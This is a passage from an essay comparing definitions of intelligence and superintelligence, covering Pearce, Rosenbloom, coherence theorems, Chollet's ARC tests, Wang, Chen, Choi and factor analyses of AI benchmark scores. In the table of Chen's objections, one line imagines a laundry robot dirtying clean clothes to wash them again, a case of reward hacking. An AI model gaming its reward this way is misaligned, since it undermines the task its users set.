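The philosopher David Pearce thinks that any definition of intelligence is a stipulation that fails to "carve Nature at the joints". Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, offers his own list of abilities as provisional. A *full-spectrum superintelligence* would have six:

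1. It combines scattered information into a unified experience of the world, as people do when they see a red ball and not separate patches of redness and roundness.
2. It has a self, or something equivalent, to which the intelligence belongs.
3. It can take the perspective of other minds.
4. It can tell what is important from what is trivial.
5. It can reason about and find its way through many kinds of conscious experience, including dreams, echolocation and states that drugs produce.
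6. It has the mathematical, verbal and pattern-matching abilities that IQ tests measure.

Pearce thinks faster computers will clearly improve only the last of these. A machine could therefore be vastly superhuman by Bostrom's standard and still lack most of what Pearce means by intelligence. It might turn all the matter it could reach into bliss or misery without understanding the difference.

Pearce's ideal also leads to a different prediction. He argues that a mind that understood every creature's feelings from the inside couldn't wantonly hurt anyone. He imagines this mind as having a far more powerful form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a stab of pain when they see somebody else get hurt. In his view, failing to grasp another creature's pain is an intellectual failure as well as a moral one, because the pain is an objective feature of the world.

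Pearce has a point that if there are facts about what pain is like, a mind that doesn't know them is missing something, however well it predicts when people will scream. But his prediction that a superintelligence would be kind depends on his definition of intelligence at least as much as the Bayesian picture depends on Bostrom's. He includes perspective-taking and knowledge of experience in "intelligence", and so gets a friendlier superintelligence. Even then, the prediction doesn't follow, because a mind that feels every pain it notices could stop looking. Pearce answers that a full-spectrum mind would have no such blind spots, but that is also part of his definition. He concedes that what matters is "hugely contentious", so his fourth ability needs a standard that his theory doesn't supply. His claim that ordinary digital computers will never be conscious in any significant way rests on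 a quantum theory of the mind that he says is not mainstream.

### Rosenbloom's three levels

In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Rosenbloom proposes three ideals rather than one, each of which includes the one before. He then sorts older definitions by which of the three they seem to be about. These include Legg and Hutter's definition, one by the psychologist W. F. Dearborn, and Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

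| Level | What it adds | Definitions at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Choosing the best action, given one's sensations, memories and goals | Legg and Hutter's, which also requires generality |
| Cumulative | Learning throughout life | Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" |
| Full-spectrum | A place in an environment, awareness, imagining futures, generality, feelings, purposes, language, collaboration, membership of a society, and education | Turing's test |

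Real minds only approximate these ideals. Rosenbloom counts an intelligence as superhuman if it approximates some level better than humans do, so a machine could be superhuman at one level and below human at another. For example, a program that finishes learning before anyone uses it might choose actions extremely well but fall short of people at lifelong learning. A badly educated agent can have perfect immediate intelligence, but it lacks full-spectrum intelligence because that ideal includes education.

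Bostrom's optimal agent would reach the cumulative level, since it keeps updating, and it would have some of the extra features, such as generality, but it might lack feelings, language and a society. Rosenbloom admits that his list of extras is somewhat ad hoc and that the influence of human intelligence may have skewed the whole scheme. This is a weakness in an account of all possible minds. Rosenbloom and Pearce both keep Bostrom's element of the concept and add to it. Rosenbloom's higher levels all include rational choice, and Pearce considers the kind of ability that IQ tests measure necessary but not sufficient. Someone who favours the Bayesian ideal could therefore call it the common core of these definitions.

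### Open-ended intelligence

The third rival gives up the core as well. In 2015 David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas proposed that intelligence is a process in which many different interacting agents become increasingly coordinated, without any goal set in advance. Their examples include the evolution of life, the development of brains, slime moulds, beehives and human societies. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel contrasted this *open-ended intelligence* with Bostrom's picture. In a review titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) argues that people don't have fixed goals that explain most of what they do. Their goals shift, and economists have struggled to describe even their financial behaviour with utility functions.

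Goertzel's best example is a growing child, who acquires facts and skills but also comes to care about entirely new things. An agent that always maximises its original utility function can learn better ways to get what it originally wanted, but it can't grow up in this sense. He expects advanced AI to outgrow the idea of intelligence as optimisation, much as we would find a dog's idea of intelligence limited if it consisted of getting meat, having sex and running around.

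It is less clear that this amounts to a definition. Weinbaum and Veitas speak of "progressively higher levels of coordination", but Goertzel describes no way to measure coordination or to compare a beehive with a physicist. He still finds his older definition, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, useful when building AI systems. He thinks we could either suppose that future superintelligent systems will find intelligence a less interesting concept or redefine intelligence to cover self-organising systems in general. He treats these as alternative "rhetorical moves", which fits premise 4 well.

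### The reply from coherence

The strongest reply is that the Bayesian ideal isn't just one option among several, because an agent that departs from it will sometimes defeat its own aims. Mathematicians and philosophers have developed three kinds of argument for this claim.

*Dutch book* arguments, which go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, are about probabilities. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent sure that it won't. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It has spent £1.20 and will get back £1, whatever the weather. Nobody can guarantee such a loss for an agent whose probabilities obey the usual rules. Philosophers have devised similar bets against agents that plan to revise their probabilities by some rule other than Bayes's.

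*Money pumps* exploit circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. It starts with apples and swaps them for cherries, then the cherries for bananas, then the bananas for apples. It now has what it started with and is three pence poorer.

*Representation theorems* connect preferences to utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between gambles and whose preferences meet four conditions:

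- It can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences don't run in circles.
- A small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a definite preference.
- If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when both have the same chance of being replaced by some third gamble.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

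These results could make the Bayesian ideal a discovery about intelligence rather than part of its definition. Engineers tend to fix systems that waste resources, rivals exploit any weakness they find, and a machine that could modify itself would have reason to repair its own flaws. If so, very capable agents should become more like the ideal whatever their initial design, and the definition of "intelligence" wouldn't matter much. Yudkowsky has also argued that an agent far more capable than us would at least look coherent to us. If we could see that it was losing money by trading in circles, we would know a better plan than its own, and it wouldn't be efficient relative to humans.

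Bayesian methods have worked well in practice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions that Alan Turing and I. J. Good used them to break the German Enigma code, and that Bayesian analysis located the wreck of Air France flight 447 in the Atlantic. But it distinguishes such uses from describing how a person, animal or machine reasons. Finding the wreck is evidence that Bayes's rule is a good guide, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would use it.

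### What coherence leaves open

The theorems don't affect premises 1 and 2, because an agent can be perfectly coherent and still be badly wrong. An agent that is certain a fair coin will land heads every time can't fall for the trick with the two tickets, but it will lose about half its bets and never learn why. Coherence also doesn't limit what an agent values.

A more awkward problem is that almost any behaviour maximises something. For any agent, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does, and 0 to every other history. By this standard a rock is a perfect utility maximiser. The agent with the fruit is also coherent if we say that it enjoys swapping and values three swaps at more than three pence. So we can't use the theorems to predict behaviour until we restrict what the agent's preferences can be about. Goertzel compares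 fitting utility functions to real people with adding epicycles in ancient astronomy, where enough extra circles could match nearly any orbit.

A good answer, from Yudkowsky's essay on optimisation power, is that we should say a system has a goal only if doing so shortens our description of what it will do. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. Recording it takes 30 bits. If we said that a mind wanted this exact sequence, we would still need 30 bits to specify what it wanted, so the description would be no shorter. By contrast, "this program wants to win at chess" is a short statement that predicts the results of thousands of games. Armstrong uses a similar test in *General Purpose Intelligence*. If a system starts from very different positions and still ends up making ice cream, ice cream is probably among its goals.

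This keeps the idea of a utility maximiser from being trivial, but it also means that we need evidence about a given machine to tell whether a short list of goals explains what it does. We can't settle that with a theorem about all agents.

The conditions in the theorems are also open to dispute, especially the first, that an agent can compare any two options. Eckersley argues that an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function, because it may need to pursue several objectives that nobody can reduce to one another. An agent that can't rank saving a forest against saving a library might swap the forest for the library, and then the library for the same forest with one tree missing, which is a loss by its own standards. But as the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023, it can avoid such losses without ranking the two, by never choosing anything worse than an option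 it has already turned down.

The pressure towards coherence may also be weaker than the argument assumes. Goertzel argues that a machine free to design any successor has a competitive advantage over one whose successors must keep its utility function. A sensible maximiser could change its goals if doing so served its current goals well enough, and Bostrom lists cases in which it might, such as making a promise that others can trust. Still, it isn't obvious that selection for success favours one fixed utility function. *Superintelligence 8* lists a closely related research question, which is whether competing self-modifying machines tend to converge on one kind of general intelligence. If they did, that would be a discovery rather than a consequence of how intelligence is defined.

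### Approaching the ideal

Even if every effective agent approaches the Bayesian ideal, that wouldn't give us a ranking of real agents, because they can fall short in different ways. One program might update perfectly on ten hypotheses while another updates roughly on a million, and which is closer to the ideal depends on how we measure closeness.

Moving towards the ideal by making a belief more accurate can even make an agent's decision worse. Suppose a bet costs 30 coins and has a 20 per cent chance of paying 100. On average it returns 20 coins, so the right choice is to decline. An agent wrongly thinks the chance of winning is 40 per cent and the prize is 50 coins. It expects to get back 0.4 × 50 = 20 coins, so it declines. If somebody then corrects only its belief about the prize, it expects 0.4 × 100 = 40 coins, accepts, and loses 10 coins on average.

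Time limits widen the gap between ideal and real agents further, because an excellent plan is useless after the deadline. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian reject perfect rationality as the foundation of AI because no real system can achieve it. They instead propose *bounded optimality*, which roughly means running the best program for an agent's hardware and environments. This is a much more useful target for engineers. It is also more relative than the Bayesian ideal, since two agents on different hardware can both be bounded-optimal even if one does far better.

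### Armstrong's other word

Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that "intelligence" had too many connotations for this purpose. He suggested that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term. He kept "intelligence" only because it was well established, and told readers to treat "superintelligence" as a synonym for a "superefficient algorithm". He called AIXI the best agent in theory, but noted that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans don't work by maximising a utility function.

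Armstrong's substitution helps to test claims about superintelligence. "A superefficient system would be very good at achieving its goals" is true by definition. "A machine that far surpassed humans in virtually all domains of interest would be superefficient" combines Bostrom's 2014 definition with Armstrong's word, and it could be false. Such a machine would have to plan well, because many domains, such as business and scientific research, involve planning. But it might write a novel, design a drug and run a company, each superbly and on request, without having an overall goal or utility function to maximise.

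So the definitional argument succeeds against anyone who infers from the word "superintelligence" alone that a machine would maximise expected utility. It is much less effective against someone who predicts this for other reasons, such as how engineers train the machine or what its rivals do to it. Pearce could decline to call a system that can outplan everyone a full-spectrum superintelligence, but the system would be just as powerful, and he would still have reason to worry about it.

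A definition can be good even if people chose it. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence to strength. It would be a mistake to insist that Mike Tyson is objectively stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because there are endless ways to compare them. "Strength" is still a useful shorthand, but it would be worthless if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or the ability to win fights. Prediction and planning seem closely enough related to share a name, since it is hard to plan without foreseeing the results. We can only learn by studying actual machines whether those that predict and plan well also have Pearce's understanding of other minds or Goertzel's capacity to develop new aims.

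## Which other definitions exist, and what makes one better than another?

People who choose a definition can choose well or badly, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed tests for telling the difference. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a precise one that scientists can use. Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, because the everyday concept isn't exact enough to settle the question. We can only ask how satisfactory it is, and whether another would be more so. He had four tests:

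1. *Similarity.* People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
2. *Exactness.* It has explicit rules of use, which connect it with other scientific concepts.
3. *Fruitfulness.* Scientists can state many general laws with it, or mathematicians can prove many theorems.
4. *Simplicity.* It is as simple as the first three tests permit.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, retells one of Carnap's examples. The word "fish" once covered most animals that live in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis*, that excludes mammals. The new concept departs from the old usage, but zoologists can say much more that is true of every animal it covers.

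The other example is probability. Scholars had spent years attacking one another's definitions of it, but Carnap noticed that they were often trying to define different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, as when a juror thinks a defendant is probably guilty. Others meant how often something happens in the long run, as when a coin lands heads half the time. Carnap thought no broader concept covers both, so the two kinds of definition weren't rivals. "Intelligence" may need a narrower definition, as "fish" did, or separate definitions for different concepts, as "probability" did.

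### The same tests, different winners

The AI researcher Pei Wang applied Carnap's tests to intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A good definition has to count an ordinary person as intelligent, but it should also leave room for animals, aliens and machines, and exclude a program that sorts a list. It shouldn't rely on words like "mind" or "thinking", which are as vague as "intelligence". It should also help people who are trying to build an intelligent machine decide what to build.

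Wang sorts existing definitions of intelligence into five types, based on brain structure, human-like behaviour, solving hard problems, a list of mental functions, or some general principle of rationality. Wang compares them to views of a mountain that, in a Chinese poem, looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. Each view takes in the whole mountain, and a machine designed to match one view may fail to match the others. Wang prefers this comparison to the common one of blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant, which many people use in the hope of putting the parts together.

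Chen used the same tests on six definitions and found a fault in each:

| Intelligence is... | One of Chen's objections |
|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Infants, animals and people who can't take the test have none |
| Solving complex problems | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | A laundry robot might dirty clean clothes so as to wash them again |
| Adapting to environments | Tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing, would count as intelligent |
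| Learning efficiently | Children learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
| Predicting | A weather forecasting system would count as intelligent |

Wang chooses a form of adaptation and Chen a form of prediction, so the tests alone don't settle which definition is best. Some of the objections are weaker than others, though. The tardigrade objection doesn't apply to Wang's definition, which counts only changes that a system makes during its lifetime in response to its own experience. The objection about children assumes that adults are clearly more intelligent, and usage is divided on that, as the earlier comparison of a quick six-year-old with a slow adult showed. Chen also reports a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which 56 per cent of respondents, who included AI researchers and engineers, agreed with Wang's definition, a higher share than for any of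 the other eight.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher who was then at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill alone proves little, because developers can buy as much of it as they like. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, or they can give it unlimited training data. His definition corrects for both, using three quantities:

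- *Priors* are the share of the information needed for a solution that the system has at the start.
- *Experience* is the relevant and new information that it receives while learning. Noise doesn't count, and neither does practice at something the system has already mastered.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing when we combine the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that succeeds in training.

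In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.2. The fast learner needs experience of 0.8, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The slow learner needs repetition and uses 2.8, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. On this task, the fast learner counts as three times as intelligent. A program that starts with the complete solution scores zero, however well it performs, because it has nothing left to generalise.

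Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program is given two examples, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but misclassifies the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest program that fits past data can perform poorly on future data. This counts against relying on Occam's razor alone, as Bennett also argued.

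Chollet acknowledges that the formula leaves several choices open. Somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much each is worth, and he calls these values subjective. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person would die at once on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore rejects measuring every mind on one absolute scale, as the Legg-Hutter score does, and thinks tests of AI should use human tasks and human performance as their standard.

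Which learner is more efficient can also depend on the target level of skill. Chen imagines a student who learns quickly until she has mastered 90 per cent of a subject and then slows down, while a classmate who started slowly speeds up. If the target is 80 per cent, the first student is the more efficient learner, but if it is 99 per cent, the classmate may be. Chollet requires a fixed target that both learners can reach, which makes the comparison exact, but a different target could reverse the result.

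Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for every bit of relevant data it uses, so it avoids Chen's other complaint, that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes unlimited data and computing power.

### The ARC tests

Chollet's formula, like the Legg-Hutter score, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He also designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

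To make the comparison with people fair, Chollet wanted tasks to require only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with. He took his list of that knowledge from developmental psychology. It covers objects and how they move, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. It excludes language and learned symbols such as arrows.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the newest version, reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for a task from the first version. But "easy for humans" is relative. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people on ARC-AGI-1, and the average score on the harder of its two public sets was 64 per cent.

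AI systems did poorly on the first version from 2019 until 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent within a set budget, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has rules that take more steps to work out. Its designers tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve all of them, and the average task took about five minutes.

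ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small interactive worlds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, lists what these worlds require, including exploration, planning, memory and finding out what the goal is. The scoring compares how many actions humans and AI systems need, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. A percentage of puzzles solved measures only skill, and doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on a million similar puzzles. Counting actions measures experience during the test, but not before it.

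*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. It takes this as support for Chollet's approach, but the comparison is about cost, which isn't in his formula. Chollet considered adding computing, time, energy and risk, but left them out because he thought efficient use of information mattered most for research at that time. A system that learns from three examples by using a huge amount of electricity would score high on his formula but low on one that included energy.

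It is also unclear whether skill at grid puzzles reflects a broader ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that the tests may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, shares much of Chollet's definition but considers the original ARC tasks too visual and too specific. The same worry applies to IQ tests, though for humans the positive manifold helps to answer it.

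### Coping without enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system in this position has limited memory and speed, and new tasks can arrive at any moment, on any subject, usually with a deadline. An emergency doctor, for example, can't read every relevant study before treating a patient, and the next patient may have something she has never seen.

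Wang uses "adaptation" to mean a sensible attempt to use past experience, whether or not it succeeds, so a system can be intelligent and still fail when the world changes so much that the past is no guide. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin replied in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that success should count for slightly more, since we judge animals and human experts partly by what they achieve. This seems to fit ordinary usage. People would hesitate to call someone brilliant whose well-reasoned plans never worked.

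For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program. In a stable environment, a program written for the job will usually beat a system that has to learn it. Wang also objects to AIXI on these grounds, because few people would call it intelligent to consider every possibility and pick the best. Legg and Hutter had argued that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources a system uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has at least an implicit time limit.

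In his 2022 paper Wang puts the point in terms of a graph of skill over time. Intelligence is closer to the slope of the line than to its height:

| Type of system | Skill over time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Flat |
| Typical machine learning | Rises during training, then levels off |
| Adaptive system | Keeps rising at a roughly steady rate |
| Superintelligence, as some imagine it | Rises faster and faster |

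If intelligence is the rate of improvement, a program that has always scored 90 on a test is less intelligent than one that went from 10 to 40 last month. But measuring that rate requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. Otherwise, marking the test differently could turn a steady rise into a slowing one.

Wang doesn't think the last line of the table is a realistic possibility. He argues that whether superintelligence makes sense depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines will probably overtake us, since their set keeps growing and ours doesn't. If it is a set of principles for adapting, a machine could apply them faster and to more problems, but there would be no higher kind of intelligence. As with Pearce's definition, adopting this one wouldn't make the machine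 any less powerful.

### Prediction and benefit

Chen's winning definition is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The second half is there because prediction alone is too passive. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they have predicted equally well, but most of us would say the one who stayed dry acted more intelligently.

Chen divides prediction into two kinds. *Reactive* prediction is fast and needs a trigger, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. *Spontaneous* prediction is slower and needs no trigger, as when someone plans a career. *Gainability*, Chen's term for the ability to benefit, consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves oil presses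 cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time.

Chen suggests testing humans and machines in simulated worlds. For example, a household robot could predict when it will rain and decide when to hang out the washing. Examiners would then check its forecast and feel how wet the clothes were. This is practical, but it yields two scores, and Chen doesn't explain how to weight them. Chen grants that someone who predicts poorly but has many ideas for action can be highly intelligent, but without weights we can't compare that person with a superb forecaster who has few ideas.

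Benefit also depends on what a system values and on its circumstances. A rich person, for example, could have reserved more presses. Chen argues that the definition is exact because it closely resembles human prediction, but this is a point about similarity rather than exactness.

Chen concludes that today's AI agents can't count as intelligent, because they don't predict spontaneously or have any benefit of their own. The claim about prediction is out of date, since current agents make plans, test them and revise them over many hours of work. The claim about benefit depends on whether achieving a goal somebody else set benefits the agent. Chen allows a person to benefit through the good of a family or a country, so it isn't obvious why achieving an assigned goal couldn't count.

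### Outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers the most exact of the four definitions. The *intelligence density* of a system is

log N ÷ C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict another.

For example, a multiplication table up to 10 × 10 has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. The method taught in schools needs the same table and perhaps 100 bits of rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and it works for numbers of any length. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the method's density is about 6.6n ÷ 800. That is less than 0.01 for single digits, about 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and about 8 for 1,000-digit numbers.

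Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit as the problems get bigger, while its description stays the same length. By this definition, the school method knows multiplication, while the table has only memorised some of it. An electronic circuit for adding numbers falls in between, because it needs more parts for longer numbers and so its density stays about constant. Choi says it computes without knowing.

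The distinction between knowing and memorising is a good one, but density gives odd results as a measure of intelligence. A single logic gate, one of the simplest parts of a computer, has a density of 0.25. A human brain, which Choi describes as holding about 10¹⁴ bits, has a far lower density on any one subject of ordinary size, so it ranks below the gate. Choi replies that what matters is whether density keeps growing. But a system can only pass or fail that test, and a multiplication program and a brain both pass, so the test can't rank one above the other. Density also doesn't measure whether the outputs are correct, which Choi treats as a separate matter.

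### Ranking four systems

The differences are easier to see with four particular systems:

- a chess engine with a fixed program
- a six-year-old child
- a current language model
- a table that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to 100 words

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table like this in 1981. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody has calculated scores for the four systems, but the definitions suggest these rankings:

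| Definition | Likely order |
|---|---|
| Chollet, with a model's training counted as experience | Child, language model, then engine and table level at about zero |
| Wang | Child, language model, then engine and table with none |
| Chen, as Chen applies it | Child, and none of the others counts |
| Chen, if assigned goals count as benefits | Language model, child, engine, table |
| Choi, by density at a modest size | Engine, language model, child, table |
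| Choi, by knowing | Child, language model and engine pass, and the table fails |

The ranking of the child and the language model is the easiest to reverse, because under Chollet's formula it depends on whether we start counting the model's experience before or after its training. A six-year-old has heard perhaps tens of millions of words, while a language model trains on trillions, so the child is far ahead if all that training counts as experience. If we start from the trained model instead, its knowledge counts as priors, and only as far as it is relevant to the task. On a task that is new to both, the model might then need no more examples than the child does, and could come out ahead.

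Under Wang's definition, the model gets some credit for taking in new information during a conversation and being able to attempt almost any request. But while the child learns all day, the model's underlying network usually stays fixed between training runs. Unless the model keeps notes, it doesn't carry what it learned into the next conversation. Chen's definition is about foresight, and a model that can predict how two drugs will interact has a lot of it.

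The chess engine's rank changes the most from one definition to another. It is brilliant only at chess and learns nothing, so it scores about zero under Chollet's and Wang's definitions. It ranks first on density because its program is much smaller than a brain or a large language model. But that ranking depends on the size of the task, because longer conversations raise the density of the model and the child, while the chessboard stays at 64 squares.

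The table, by contrast, never ranks above any of the other three. It learns nothing, predicts nothing and has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. It could move up only under a definition based solely on performance, such as the Legg-Hutter score, on which a large enough table can do well. One system can dominate another across all the definitions worth considering, just as it can across tasks, and then we can rank the two without choosing a definition. Wang therefore goes too far in writing that no common comparison is meaningful between AI systems designed around very different definitions.

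### Is intelligence a natural kind?

Some categories exist whether or not people find them useful. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and this explains gold's colour, density and melting point. Philosophers call such a category a *natural kind*. If intelligence were one, the definitions above would be competing guesses about its underlying nature, and future research could show that most of them were wrong.

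No one has yet found a property that defines intelligence the way having 79 protons defines gold. The best candidate in humans is whatever causes the general factor, but several different causes would explain the correlations between test scores equally well. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (2018), the philosopher Davide Serpico argued that the standard idea of intelligence as a general, highly heritable ability doesn't match a natural division in human psychology.

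Serpico considered a looser alternative from the philosopher Richard Boyd, but had doubts about it too. Boyd held that a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are the usual example. Common descent and interbreeding keep stripes and four legs common among tigers, but a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Human intelligence could be a similar cluster. Memory, reasoning, learning and planning go together in people, perhaps because they share executive processes or help one another develop during childhood.

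Even if the cluster is real in humans, the mechanisms that hold it together may not exist in a machine. The chess engine plans without learning, for example, and Block's table converses without planning. When a machine has some of the properties but not others, we can't use the human cluster to decide which one to call intelligence.

What we call intelligent seems to depend on human purposes. Chollet points out that people don't see an octopus's camouflage as intelligent, although it is complex and adapts quickly, and that they seldom call markets or biological evolution intelligent, although both fit many accepted definitions. We use the word for things that resemble us and do things we care about. Choi tries to avoid the issue by saying that if intelligence is a natural kind, density measures it, and if not, density still measures something real. The first claim doesn't follow, because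 intelligence could be a natural kind other than density. The second is fair, but measuring something real isn't enough to make density a measure of intelligence, since a person's height is real too.

### Better and worse definitions

Even when human purposes shape a concept, some definitions serve those purposes better than others. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact, simple and easy to test, but it is useless because it has almost nothing to do with what anyone means by the word. Defining intelligence as "the ability to think well" is close to ordinary usage, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a language model is more intelligent than a child.

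Wang accepts that there is no objective standard for choosing a definition, but denies that the choice is arbitrary. He says that in practice researchers score each definition by a weighted sum of its marks on the four tests, but disagree about the weights. Definitions of intelligence can then be ranked much as intelligent systems can. If one definition does at least as well as another on all four tests and better on at least one, it is better whatever the weights. Otherwise, which is better may depend on what we want the definition for.

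Facts can also change how we rate a definition. Carnap mentioned psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoping to find laws that connected it with other things, and who dropped the concept when they found none. The same could happen to Chollet's definition. If systems that learned grid puzzles efficiently turned out to be no better at learning chemistry or plumbing, his definition would be less fruitful than he hoped, and pointing out that it was only a definition would not change that.

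Carnap's treatment of probability suggests a way to reduce the disagreement. Chollet and Wang both distinguish what a system can do now from how efficiently it learns to do more, and use "intelligence" only for the second. Boring's definition, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, mostly concern what a system can do. These look like two concepts under one name. The language model is far more skilled than the six-year-old at writing contracts, and the child learned to talk from far fewer words. Nobody who knows the facts disputes either statement, and for many purposes only one of them matters. Someone who needs a contract written needs to know about skill, while someone who wants to predict how a system will cope with a disease no doctor has seen also needs to know how well it learns.

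## Do the test scores of AI systems fall along one dimension?

Most comparisons of AI systems use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A new language model is usually released with scores on a dozen or more benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. If one system scored highest on every benchmark, it would rank first however the benchmarks were weighted. Human test scores partly fit this pattern, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others (the positive manifold). Researchers have therefore applied factor analysis, the method behind g, to the scores of AI systems.

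Nearly every study finds that AI systems' test scores correlate positively and that one dimension accounts for much of the variance, often more than in people. This result is harder to interpret because AI models differ from human test-takers.

### How models differ from human test-takers

Krakauer lists several differences between AI models and the people in a study. People in a study are roughly independent of one another, but developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet, so two models may do well on the same questions because they learned from the same pages. Developers also know the main benchmarks and try to raise their models' scores on them.

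Many models are also closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and warned that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) Treating them as separate test-takers makes the sample seem larger and more varied than it is.

Later models are also better at almost everything, which by itself creates correlations between skills. Suppose skill at algebra and skill at history are unrelated among models from the same year, but the next year's models are three standard deviations better at both. In a sample with equal numbers from the two years, the two skills correlate at about 0.69. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary correlates with throwing distance because both increase with age.

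### A general factor in 591 models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) closely followed the methods of human intelligence research. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates in several steps, the last by comparing the models' names, and kept 591. Names don't reliably show which models were derived from others, so some related models probably remained, though two larger samples gave very similar results.

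Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of school and professional subjects. The other three covered everyday situations, arithmetic word problems and ambiguous sentences. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in scores.

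Part of the difference from humans comes from the tests themselves. Models don't get tired, so a test can have hundreds of questions and very little random error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. The tests were also very similar. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly one test counted three times, and none of the 12 tests required spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge.

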